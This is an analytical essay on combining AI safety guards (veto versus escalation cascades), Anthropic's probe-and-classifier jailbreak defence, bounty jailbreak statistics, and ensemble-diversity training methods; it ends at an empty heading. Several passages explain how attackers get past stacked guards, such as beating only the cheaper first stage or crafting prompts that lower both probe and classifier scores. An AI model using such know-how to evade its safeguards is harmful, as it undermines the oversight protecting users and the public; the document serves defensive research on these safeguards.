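The face detector reports a face only if every stage accepts the input. A developer who builds a stack of guards the same way has to decide which exchanges correspond to faces.

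If harmful exchanges take the place of the faces, the stack blocks an exchange only when every guard flags it, and any guard can clear it. This is the strictest form of escalation cascade, where an exchange cleared by the guard that uses less compute never reaches the one that uses more. If harmless exchanges take the place of the faces, the stack follows the veto rule, admitting an exchange only when every guard passes it and letting any guard block it.

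Suppose two guards each catch 90% of harmful exchanges and flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Misses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 10% | 1% |
| Veto: either guard can block | 1% | 1.99% |
| Escalation: both guards must flag | 19% | 0.01% |

In the escalation cascade, where both guards have to flag an exchange, they catch 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, of the attacks. With the same two guards, the escalation cascade misses 19 times as many attacks as the veto, while the veto wrongly refuses about 200 times as many harmless exchanges.

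In practice, a developer would lower the thresholds in an escalation cascade, as Viola and Jones did. If the first guard catches 99% of harmful exchanges and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the second guard is unchanged, the cascade misses 10.9% of harmful exchanges and wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless ones. The second guard also runs on only about a tenth of the traffic. Because false refusals are now so rare, the developer can lower the second threshold too. With both guards at 99% and 10%, the cascade misses 1.99% and wrongly refuses 1%, which is fewer misses than the original single guard at the same rate of false refusals. These figures are optimistic, because harmless exchanges that the first guard wrongly flags are probably harder than average for the second.

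At fixed thresholds, however, an escalation cascade always misses at least as many attacks as its worst stage. If the first guard misses 5% of attacks, no second guard can bring the total below 5%. An attacker needs to get past only one guard, and the first is usually weaker and takes less compute. Someone hiding from the face detector has the same advantage, since covering the eyes is usually enough.

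With a veto, an attacker has to beat every guard at once, but the guards' false refusals add up. Ten guards that each pass 99% of the harmless traffic reaching them would refuse nearly 10% of it in total. To keep the total at 0.1%, each could refuse only about 0.01%. The face detector avoids this problem because only windows with faces have to pass all 38 stages, and those are rare. Under a veto, nearly all ordinary traffic has to pass every guard, so the cascade also saves little computation.

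### What the next guard would train on

The Viola-Jones method trains each stage on inputs that the earlier stages wrongly accepted. The proposal to train one guard on the inputs that the others missed applies the same idea. If any guard can block an input by itself, the wrongly accepted inputs are attacks that every existing guard missed. The new guard would train on those attacks and a sample of harmless traffic, and it could then block similar attacks.

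In an escalation cascade, the same method collects harmless exchanges that the earlier guards wrongly flagged. The next guard learns to clear them, which reduces false refusals but does nothing about attacks that the first guard missed. Training the second guard on those attacks would not help, because the first guard clears them before they reach the second. To catch them, the developer would have to retrain the first guard, lower its threshold, or let the second guard check more traffic.

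Developers can also collect a first stage's false alarms more easily than its misses. They see millions of ordinary conversations, so harmless exchanges that the stage flags are plentiful. Successful attacks are scarce, and somebody has to find each new technique and confirm that it draws out harmful information. In tests of four systems at Anthropic, human attackers found 21 serious jailbreaks in about 1.7 million queries. One jailbreak can supply many training examples, but they all use the same technique. Viola and Jones, by contrast, could search 350 million windows for new mistakes without anyone having to label them.

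### Anthropic's two cascades

Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's escalation cascade in steps, to reduce the cost of running the exchange classifier. Their first cascade put a small exchange classifier in front of a larger one, which was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small language model. The small classifier was about a third of the larger one's size and cost. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. This also sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier, and if that classifier cleared an exchange, the user saw no refusal.

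If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes about 0.33 units and the second about 0.10. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the total because it reads everything. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from a newer version of the larger classifier and a more efficient way of running it, which together cut compute to a third even without the cascade.

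The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which needs almost no computation. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the computation falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier cascade's. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first-generation guards.

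The system judges escalated exchanges by a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier), so a high enough probe score can block an exchange that the classifier alone would clear. If the probe gives +5 and the classifier −3, the average is +1.4, above a threshold of zero. Blocking therefore doesn't require both guards to flag, but the probe can still clear an exchange alone, because the classifier runs only on exchanges that reach the escalation threshold.

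Anthropic adopted the structure of a detection cascade without the Viola-Jones training method. Cunningham and colleagues trained both stages of the first cascade with their standard procedure, on synthetic data, and did not build the second stage's training set from the first stage's mistakes. They reused the same data for the probe.

### Training the probe

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one began with the same words, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that opening a 50% probability of harm, even though nothing in it is harmful.

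Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving higher-scoring tokens more weight in training. A token's weight is proportional to exp(z), where z is the probe's current score for it, so a token scoring +2 counts nearly 150 times as much as one scoring −3. Harmless openings soon have little effect, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty, which suits a system where a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

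They also average the scores of 16 consecutive tokens during training. If one token scores +16 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −0.9, so a single odd token does not trigger a flag. Both changes improved the probe, and using them together worked best. The probe also did better with activations from every layer than from only some layers. With all layers, about 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded against it.

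### Do the probe and the classifier make different errors?

Cunningham and colleagues compared the guards on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get harmful answers. None of the testers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. Each guard or combination had a threshold that blocked 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The probe alone did better than the small text classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped much less.

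Cunningham and colleagues explain the difference with Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between two guards' rankings of all the exchanges by score. The rank correlation was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two text classifiers.

The most likely cause of this lower correlation is that the probe reads activations instead of text. The probe was not trained on the classifier's misses. It learned from about a quarter of the same training data, with labels from another text classifier. This result gives developers who want a second guard with different errors a reason to choose a different kind of input, but it does not show whether training on residual errors would have added anything.

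The researchers chose the weights for each pair of guards to minimise attack success on the same exchanges they used to report the result, so the combinations look somewhat better than they are. The effect is probably small for the probe and the larger classifier, because there was only one weight to choose and equal weights were close to the best.

A low rank correlation also does not show that two guards miss different attacks. The correlation depends on how the guards rank all 7,000 exchanges, but each guard misses only a small share of them. Two guards could rank the attacks they both catch differently and still miss the same few. The lower attack success rate of the average is more direct evidence that the probe and the classifier complement each other.

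The most serious limit is that the attacks were recorded beforehand. Anthropic suggests that a model's internal representations are harder to manipulate than its output, but these attackers had no reason to target a probe. An attacker who knows that the system uses one can look for prompts that lower both scores, and we can infer little about how hard that would be from the correlation on old attacks.

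### Results for the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack each system as it ran. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without guards would give. The table shows compute relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per million queries |
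|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

Moving from the exchange classifier to the first cascade cut computation by more than four-fifths without changing the jailbreak rate. The probe then removed most of the remaining computation.

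The production system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the version of the original 2025 design that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for comparison. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it uses the 2025 system's own rate of 0.38% as the baseline. The production system also refused more traffic than either the exchange classifier or the first cascade.

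The production system had the lowest jailbreak rate, but one jailbreak is too few to show that it is more robust than the first cascade. If its true rate were the same as the first cascade's, 198,000 queries would produce at most one jailbreak about 48% of the time. Even at the separate classifiers' rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The evidence for reading prompts and answers together is stronger, because the three systems that do so had eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries between them, less than half the separate classifiers' rate.

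The test conditions also changed. The guards protected different models. Before testing the cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Better-informed and better-paid testers should find more jailbreaks per query, so these changes may hide some of the newer systems' improvement.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and needed 30 hours to find the one serious jailbreak. None found a universal jailbreak in the strongest sense, one that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the normal detail. Attackers found four of those against the older pair of classifiers, which took 27 hours each on average, and one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

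The paid testing likewise found no universal jailbreaks against the first cascade, but expert attackers outside that programme found some, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools. The lack of universal jailbreaks in paid tests is therefore weak evidence about what a determined expert could do, including against the production system.

Some attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

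### Later results

In the same month as Anthropic, Google DeepMind published a design that also combines a probe with a language-model classifier. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a review of new research, calls the two architectures strikingly similar. The two companies reached this arrangement independently, which is some evidence that it is practical, though both had the same strong reason to reduce computing costs.

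Automated attackers have since overtaken the paid human testers. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that the company had met its goal of having an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. The company had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. According to an article by the Chinese technology publication 智东西, *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), the system, called Anvil and built on Claude, found more severe jailbreaks than people did in 23 of 24 biology comparisons and tied in the other. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions.

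The classifiers in those bounties may differ from the January system, but the results still make the earlier jailbreak rates harder to rely on. Those rates measure how often people succeeded, and an attacker can now use an AI system to search for jailbreaks. Defenders could use the same tools to generate attacks that existing guards miss, which are otherwise too scarce to train a new guard on.

A guard also has to be running to catch anything, so diversity among the guards does not help when they are off. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software faults could be as effective as a jailbreak. Constantin, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), reported a much larger gap, in which Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

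Anthropic has also added a check that does not depend on whether the probe escalates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That false-positive rate would be far too high for a guard that refuses requests, but each assessment includes a priority score for human review. Since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. Such a check can find attacks that the first stage of an escalation cascade cleared and so never passed to the second.

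## Can classifiers be trained directly to disagree?

Boosting and detection cascades make classifiers differ by choosing the examples each one trains on. A developer can instead change the loss, the quantity that training reduces, to reward a classifier for disagreeing with the rest of its ensemble. The idea comes from regression, where each model predicts a number and the ensemble averages the predictions. An exact formula shows how much disagreement helps such an ensemble.

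### The ambiguity decomposition

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) proved that an averaged ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction. They called the subtracted term the ambiguity.

To derive the formula, let fᵢ be the prediction of member i, f̄ the average of all the predictions, and t the true value. A member's error is its distance from the ensemble plus the ensemble's own error, so

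(fᵢ − t)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − t)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − t).

Averaging over the members removes the last term, because their distances above and below f̄ cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − t)² = average of (fᵢ − t)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The same holds for a weighted average if the weights are positive and sum to one. In the table, the true value is 10.

| Members' predictions | Ensemble's prediction | Members' average error | Ambiguity | Ensemble's error |
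|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 12, 14 | 11 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 1 |
| 13, 12, 14 | 13 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 9 |

The rows differ only in the first member's prediction, which is 3 too low in one row and 3 too high in the other. The members are equally accurate in both rows, but the ensemble's error is nine times as large when they all err in the same direction.

Since the ambiguity is never negative, the ensemble's error is never higher than the average error of its members. But it can be higher than the best member's error, as in the second row, where the member that predicts 12 has an error of only 4.

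Ambiguity can be measured on unlabelled data because calculating it does not require the true value. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose new training examples for five networks. At each step they labelled whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed about most, and the ensemble learned a simple test function more accurately than it did from randomly chosen examples. A developer could likewise send human reviewers the exchanges on which guards disagree. But guards can agree and still be wrong, so this kind of review would miss the worst co-failures, in which every guard gives an attack the same low score.

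### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, built disagreement into training. Their method trains all the members at once and gives member i the loss

½(fᵢ − t)² + λpᵢ, where pᵢ = (fᵢ − f̄) × the sum of (fⱼ − f̄) over the other members.

The members' deviations from the average sum to zero, so the other members' deviations sum to −(fᵢ − f̄), and pᵢ equals −(fᵢ − f̄)². A member therefore lowers its loss by moving away from the average. The coefficient λ (lambda) sets how much weight this gets relative to the member's own accuracy.

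Training adjusts each prediction in the direction opposite to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the prediction rises. In negative correlation learning the gradient is

(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄), which equals (1 − λ)(fᵢ − t) + λ(f̄ − t).

At λ = 0, each member corrects only its own error, as in independent training. At λ = 1, every member receives the same correction, based only on the ensemble's error, so the members train as if they were parts of one large model.

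In the first row of the table, the member that predicts 7 has a gradient of −3 + 4λ. When λ is below 0.75, training raises its prediction towards the true value of 10. When λ is above 0.75, training lowers its prediction further, because the ensemble's prediction of 11 is too high and lowering this member's prediction helps correct that.

Liu and Yao obtained this gradient by treating f̄ as a constant, although it changes whenever a member does. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, showed that the result is still sound because, apart from a constant factor, it is the gradient of the members' average error minus λ times the ambiguity.

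### How large λ can be

Brown and colleagues derived an upper limit on λ from the curvature of the loss with respect to one member's prediction. The curvature is proportional to 1 − λ(1 − 1/M), where M is the number of members, so it is positive only if λ is below M/(M − 1). This limit is 2 for two members, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. Above the limit, the loss has no minimum, and training can only make the network's weights larger and larger.

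The limit on λ is tighter when all the members' predictions can change at once. By the ambiguity decomposition, the average error minus λ times the ambiguity equals the ensemble's error plus (1 − λ) times the ambiguity. If λ exceeds 1, moving the predictions apart while keeping their average fixed reduces this total without bound. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues proved in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) that the limit of 1 also applies to a broad class of other losses.

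Within these limits the method worked well on some regression problems. Brown and colleagues trained 12 small networks to predict a chemical property of drug-like molecules. With negative correlation learning the ensemble's mean squared error was 0.587, compared with 0.769 when the networks were trained independently. The method beat bagging and boosting on an artificial problem with noisy data, but did worse than both at predicting Boston house prices. The method helped most in large ensembles of very simple networks, and the gain shrank as the networks became more complex.

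One reason may be that rewarding disagreement gives an ensemble more freedom to fit its training data. In *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, Reeve and Brown (2018) describe diversity as a form of inverse regularisation, the opposite of restraining a model so that it does not overfit. This can help simple networks, but complex ones may already have too much freedom.

### Targeting disagreement instead of errors

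In negative correlation learning, all the classifiers adjust to one another throughout training, whereas AdaBoost leaves earlier classifiers unchanged when it adds a new one. To add a guard by negative correlation learning, a developer would have to either retrain the guards already in use or keep them fixed, in which case only the new guard would adjust to the others.

The two methods also respond differently to shared errors. AdaBoost keeps raising the weight of an example that successive classifiers get wrong, but negative correlation learning has no such weights. When all the members make the same wrong prediction, fᵢ equals f̄ and the penalty has no effect on the gradient, whatever the value of λ, so each member gets the same correction as it would in independent training. In a stack where any guard can veto an input, a harmful input gets through only if every guard misses it, so boosting's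 focus on errors is closer to what the developer needs.

An earlier method falls between the two. In 1996 Bruce Rosen trained networks one after another and penalised each new network when its errors correlated with those of the previous ones. This is closer to training a guard on what the others missed, because the penalty depends on the earlier networks' errors and not just their predictions.

### Results with deep networks

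*Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik, 2020) extended negative correlation learning to other losses, including those that classifiers use. Its training objective is λ times the ensemble's loss plus (1 − λ) times the members' average loss. For squared error, this is the same as negative correlation learning. Setting λ = 0 trains the members independently, and setting λ = 1 trains them fully jointly.

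They tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with 16 networks per ensemble.

| Type of member | Parameters per member | λ with the best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights limited to +1 or −1 | 88,100 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Ordinary weights | 88,100 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Ordinary weights, larger network | 706,468 | 0 to 0.7 |

Fully joint training reached the lowest training loss for all three types of network, but on new images it was among the best settings only for the weakest networks.

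A larger study found the same dependence on size. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, using four ways to encourage or discourage disagreement. Most ensembles had four members.

| Change to training | Ensembles of small networks | Ensembles of large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage disagreement | Better in 73% of 86 | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
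| Discourage disagreement | Worse in 56% of 82 | As good or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, ordinary training gave 71.5% accuracy. Moderate encouragement of disagreement gave 71.1%, and strong encouragement 70.2%.

Fully joint training did much worse. Jeffares and colleagues compared it with independent training on ImageNet for eight kinds of network, and independent training was more accurate every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, five copies of ResNet-18, a standard network, reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

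### Why forced disagreement can fail

Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to changes in predictions that were already confident and correct. Suppose three classifiers each give the right answer a probability of 0.99. They can disagree only if at least one becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.86, and the others cannot make up the difference because a probability cannot exceed 1. Large networks make many confident, correct predictions. Abe and colleagues found that most of the extra disagreement fell on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly, whereas ideally training would create disagreement only where the ensemble would otherwise make a mistake.

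By their account, regression should avoid the problem, because a prediction that is too high can offset one that is too low. They confirmed that even large regression networks can benefit from being encouraged to disagree. *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning* (2019) also relies on errors cancelling in this way.

Jeffares and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call learner collusion. Suppose two members both predict 10, the true value, and training then shifts one to 15 and the other to 5. Their average is still 10. The members' average error and their ambiguity have both risen by 25, so at λ = 1 the loss is unchanged. The disagreement is useless, but the loss doesn't penalize it. On new inputs the two shifts may no longer cancel.

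They looked for signs of this on four regression datasets:

- Ambiguity stayed fairly low for most values of λ and then rose steeply as λ approached 1.
- In jointly trained ensembles, subtracting each member's constant bias typically removed about half of the ambiguity without changing the ensemble's predictions.
- Removing a few members at random did little harm at lower values of λ, but raised the error sharply near 1.

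On image classification, joint training also produced a much larger gap between training loss and test loss. Jeffares and colleagues still consider partly joint training a possible direction, because these problems usually appeared only near λ = 1.

Later work disputes their explanation. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) describes a system that decodes speech from brain recordings and is trained with a single loss on averaged logits. The resulting diversity carried over to new data. The paper also points out that inflating diversity does not lower the loss, because the members' own errors rise by the same amount, as the example with 15 and 5 shows. But useless disagreement can develop even if it does not lower the loss, and the experiments that removed members suggest that it did.

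*Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) reports a different failure. Minimising the joint loss directly left that loss higher than an alternative method did, even on the training data. The paper attributes this to the many different sets of members that can produce the same average. Buschjäger and colleagues, by contrast, got their lowest training loss from joint training, so it can probably fail in more than one way.

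Some researchers therefore encourage differences in other ways. *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) applies its penalty to the networks' features rather than their final predictions, and reports that this works well. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) applies a penalty to gradient directions to defend against attacks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses negative correlation learning for language models but trains them one at a time, because joint training may collapse.

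Developers can also get diversity without a penalty by combining different kinds of model. Abe and colleagues compared more than 1,000 such ensembles. When the members were equally accurate, mixing architectures helped slightly. But the best ensembles consisted of the most accurate networks, which mostly agreed. This suggests improving individual guards before trying to make them differ, although the study didn't use images chosen to fool the networks.

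### Averaged guard scores

None of these experiments involved guards, so we have to use the mathematics to work out how far their results transfer. The decomposition applies well when a stack averages logits, as Anthropic's production system does for escalated exchanges. That system's weights are positive and sum to one, as the decomposition requires.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. If a guard gives an exchange a logit of z, its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + exp(−z)) when the exchange is harmful and ln(1 + exp(z)) when it is harmless. Jeffares and colleagues show that, as with squared error, the loss of the averaged logits equals the members' average loss minus a measure of their spread. For example, two equally weighted guards with logits of +3 and −1 have an averaged logit of +1.

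| Exchange | Loss of each guard | Average loss | Loss of the stack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.05 and 1.31 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Harmless | 3.05 and 0.31 | 1.68 | 1.31 | 0.37 |

The difference is the same in both rows, so a developer can measure this spread on unlabelled traffic, as they can with squared error. If the stack averages probabilities instead, its loss still cannot exceed the average loss, but the spread depends on the correct label.

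Averaging logits also weakens the objection about confident predictions. A logit has no upper limit, so a higher score from one guard can offset a lower score from another. But Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training did badly with averaged logits too.

A lower loss does not always mean fewer misses. If the guards' logits for a harmful exchange were +3 and −5, their spread would be even larger, but the average would be −1 and a threshold of zero would let the exchange through. The decomposition compares the stack with its average member, but it does not give the miss rate at a fixed false-refusal rate.

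Joint training is also risky when one guard sometimes acts alone. Anthropic's probe clears most traffic by itself. If it and the larger classifier had learned to cancel each other's errors, nothing would correct the probe's errors on that traffic. Switching off either guard would likewise leave the other's errors uncorrected.

Averaging linear probes that read the same activations gives another linear probe, whose weights are the average of theirs. So even if the probes are trained to disagree, their average cannot make any decision that a single probe could not.

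### What fails under a veto

When guards share a scale and a threshold, a veto is equivalent to using the highest score in the stack. The ambiguity decomposition doesn't apply to this rule, because its derivation requires the guards' differences from the combined score to cancel out. No guard can score above the highest score, so nothing offsets the guards that score below it.

Suppose three guards score an exchange 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, where the ideal score is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one.

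| Exchange | Members' average squared error | Squared error of the averaged score | Squared error of the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Harmless | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Averaging improves on the average guard for both harmful and harmless exchanges. A veto catches a harmful exchange if any guard flags it, but it also refuses a harmless one if any guard flags it. A penalty that rewards disagreement on every exchange would therefore encourage false refusals. A developer using a veto would want guards to disagree only when an exchange is harmful and some of them miss it.

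Even on harmful exchanges, a difference in scores may not help. With a threshold of 0.5, two guards that score an attack at 0.4 and 0.01 disagree considerably, but both miss it. And if training adds a constant to one guard's scores and subtracts it from another's, the disagreement this creates disappears once the developer sets each guard's threshold separately to meet its false-refusal budget.

Several linear probes can be more useful under a veto than in an average, because the highest of several linear scores is not linear. Each probe could respond to a different kind of attack, but the probes may not specialise unless they are trained to. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which several small classifiers use the features of one fixed network. Ordinary training can lead these classifiers to make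 nearly the same decisions, so the paper adds an objective that encourages them to behave differently on inputs unlike the normal training data.

The guards could also be trained directly on their highest score. On a harmful example, this would correct only the guard that already gives the highest score, much as multiple choice learning trains only the member that does best on each example. Some members may then receive no training. Buschjäger and colleagues tried a version of multiple choice learning with their weakest networks and got about 5% accuracy, worse than a single network. But they averaged the members' predictions, so networks that had learned nothing about an image could dilute the answer of one that had. Under a veto, a guard that specialises in one kind of attack can safely give other attacks a low score, as long as another guard catches them.

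## Why does measured diversity predict accuracy so poorly?

Negative correlation learning builds disagreement into training. A developer can instead train many classifiers in the ordinary way, then pick the most diverse set using a diversity measure, a statistic that summarises how differently the members of an ensemble err. Researchers have proposed dozens of these measures, hoping that more diverse ensembles would also be more accurate.

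On real data, measured diversity is usually only weakly related to ensemble accuracy. Most of the measures don't account for how accurate the members are, and they give little information about how many members fail on the same input. Whether disagreement helps also depends on the combination rule and on the correct answer, so a veto rule can work best with guards that score as less diverse.

### Measures for two classifiers

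Suppose a developer tests two guards on the same N attacks. Let a be the number of attacks that both guards catch, b the number that only the first catches, c the number that only the second catches, and d the number that both miss. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, examine four measures based on these counts:

- The Q statistic is (ad − bc)/(ad + bc). It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for independent guards.
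- The correlation ρ is (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)). This is the same ρ as in the formula for the joint miss rate of two guards.
- Disagreement is (b + c)/N, the share of attacks that exactly one guard catches.
- Double fault is d/N, the share that both miss.

Diversity is greater when disagreement is high and the other three measures are low. For an ensemble of more than two members, researchers average each measure over all pairs.

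Suppose the existing guard misses 10 of 100 attacks, and the developer is choosing between two candidates for a second guard. Both candidates add the same number of false refusals.

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the candidate misses | 10 | 50 |
| Both guards catch | 84 | 46 |
| Only the existing guard catches | 6 | 44 |
| Only the candidate catches | 6 | 4 |
| Both guards miss | 4 | 6 |
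| Q | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Correlation | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Disagreement | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Double fault | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Y looks more diverse on Q, correlation and disagreement, but X is the better choice under a veto because it leaves four attacks uncaught instead of six. Y differs from the existing guard mainly because it is wrong so often. Double fault ranks X and Y correctly because, for two guards under a veto, it is the joint miss rate.

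Q also reaches its extremes too easily, because it takes only one empty cell in the table. Two guards that each miss 10% of attacks, with no misses in common, have a Q of −1, although their correlation is only −0.11. Q is 1 whenever one guard misses every attack the other misses, even if it also misses many more.

### Measures for a whole ensemble

Kuncheva and Whitaker also examine six measures that use the number of members that are right on each input:

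- The entropy measure is highest when the members split as evenly as possible between right and wrong.
- Kohavi-Wolpert variance multiplies the share of members that are right by the share that are wrong, and averages the result over all inputs.
- Interrater agreement, or κ (kappa), measures how far the members agree beyond what chance would produce at their average accuracy.
- Difficulty is the variance, across inputs, of the share of members that are right. It is high when some inputs are easy for every member and others are hard for every member.
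- Generalised diversity compares the chance that two randomly chosen members both fail with the chance that one does.
- Coincident failure diversity leaves out the inputs that every member gets right. It is highest when no input defeats more than one member.

Several of these diversity measures repeat the same information. With L members, Kohavi-Wolpert variance is (L − 1)/(2L) times the average disagreement, so the two have the same correlation with accuracy. Disagreement and average accuracy together determine κ. With three members, the entropy measure is 1.5 times disagreement.

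### Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments

Kuncheva and Whitaker ran four experiments to see whether the ten measures track an ensemble's accuracy. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the ensembles in exactly the same order and −1 when the order is exactly reversed. The table shows the correlations without their signs. The first three rows give correlations with the majority vote's gain over the ensemble's best member, and the last row gives correlations with the ensemble's accuracy.

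| Data | Ensembles | Correlation with diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers to 1,000 inputs | 3, 5 or 9 classifiers, all pairs about equally dependent | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Every possible pattern of answers to 30 inputs | 563 ensembles of 3 classifiers, each 60% accurate | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Breast tumour samples from 569 patients | 14,700 ensembles of 3 classifiers | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Speech sounds and an artificial dataset | 500 ensembles of 9 classifiers for each method and dataset | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

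The simulation was the most favourable test. All the classifiers in an ensemble had about the same accuracy, every pair had about the same Q, and the ensembles were spread almost evenly over a wide range of Q values. Under these conditions, any of the ten measures predicts the gain well. Even here, the worst ensembles combined similar but not identical classifiers, and some of these ensembles were less accurate than their best member.

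The second experiment did not require all pairs to be alike, and the correlations fell. In one of its ensembles, the average Q is −0.16, which suggests useful diversity. But the majority vote gets only 17 of the 30 inputs right, while each member gets 18. The average hides a pair with a Q of 0.75 because the other two pairs have values of −0.72 and −0.50.

Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten features of the breast tumour data among three classifiers in thousands of ways. Ensembles with more double faults and a higher difficulty score, both signs of low diversity, gained more over their best member. A likely explanation is that weak classifiers share more errors but also leave more room for improvement.

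In the last experiment, each classifier either learned from a random sample of the data or used randomly chosen weights. The correlations varied widely around their averages. For neural networks trained on the speech data, the correlation between double fault and the majority vote's accuracy was −0.95, so a measure can work very well in a particular setting. But it is hard to know in advance which measure will work in which setting.

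Kuncheva and Whitaker point out that the gains on the breast tumour data were small, perhaps too small for the measures to detect. They also suggest AdaBoost ensembles, which vary more, might show a clearer relationship. The contrast with the simulation partly supports this, since a correlation is easier to find when diversity varies widely.

### Ten combination rules

*Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers* (Shipp and Kuncheva, 2002) tested the same measures with ten combination rules. It reused the breast tumour data, with 14,700 ensembles, and added 560 ensembles for predicting diabetes. It compared diversity with the ensemble's accuracy instead of its gain over the best member. The table shows some of the correlations for a majority vote.

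| Measure | Breast tumours | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Q | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Disagreement | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Coincident failure diversity | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Double fault | −0.42 | −0.57 |
| Difficulty | −0.60 | −0.42 |

Only double fault and difficulty tracked accuracy reasonably well on both datasets, and only for the majority vote and a closely related rule. Shipp and Kuncheva suspect this is because neither is purely a measure of diversity. If two independent guards each miss 20% of attacks, their double fault is 4%. If each guard's miss rate drops to 10%, their double fault drops to 1%, although the guards are still independent. So double fault predicts the ensemble's accuracy partly because it reflects how accurate the individual members are.

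One of the ten rules, called the Oracle, counts an ensemble as right whenever at least one member is right. For most classification problems this is only a theoretical upper limit, since nobody knows which member is right. But a veto does catch an attack whenever at least one member flags it. Every diversity measure correlated more strongly with the Oracle's accuracy than with that of any other rule, which suggests that the measures may predict a veto's missed attacks better than a majority vote's errors. The comparison applies only to attacks, because a veto gets a harmless exchange right only if every member does.

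### Three guards and ten attacks

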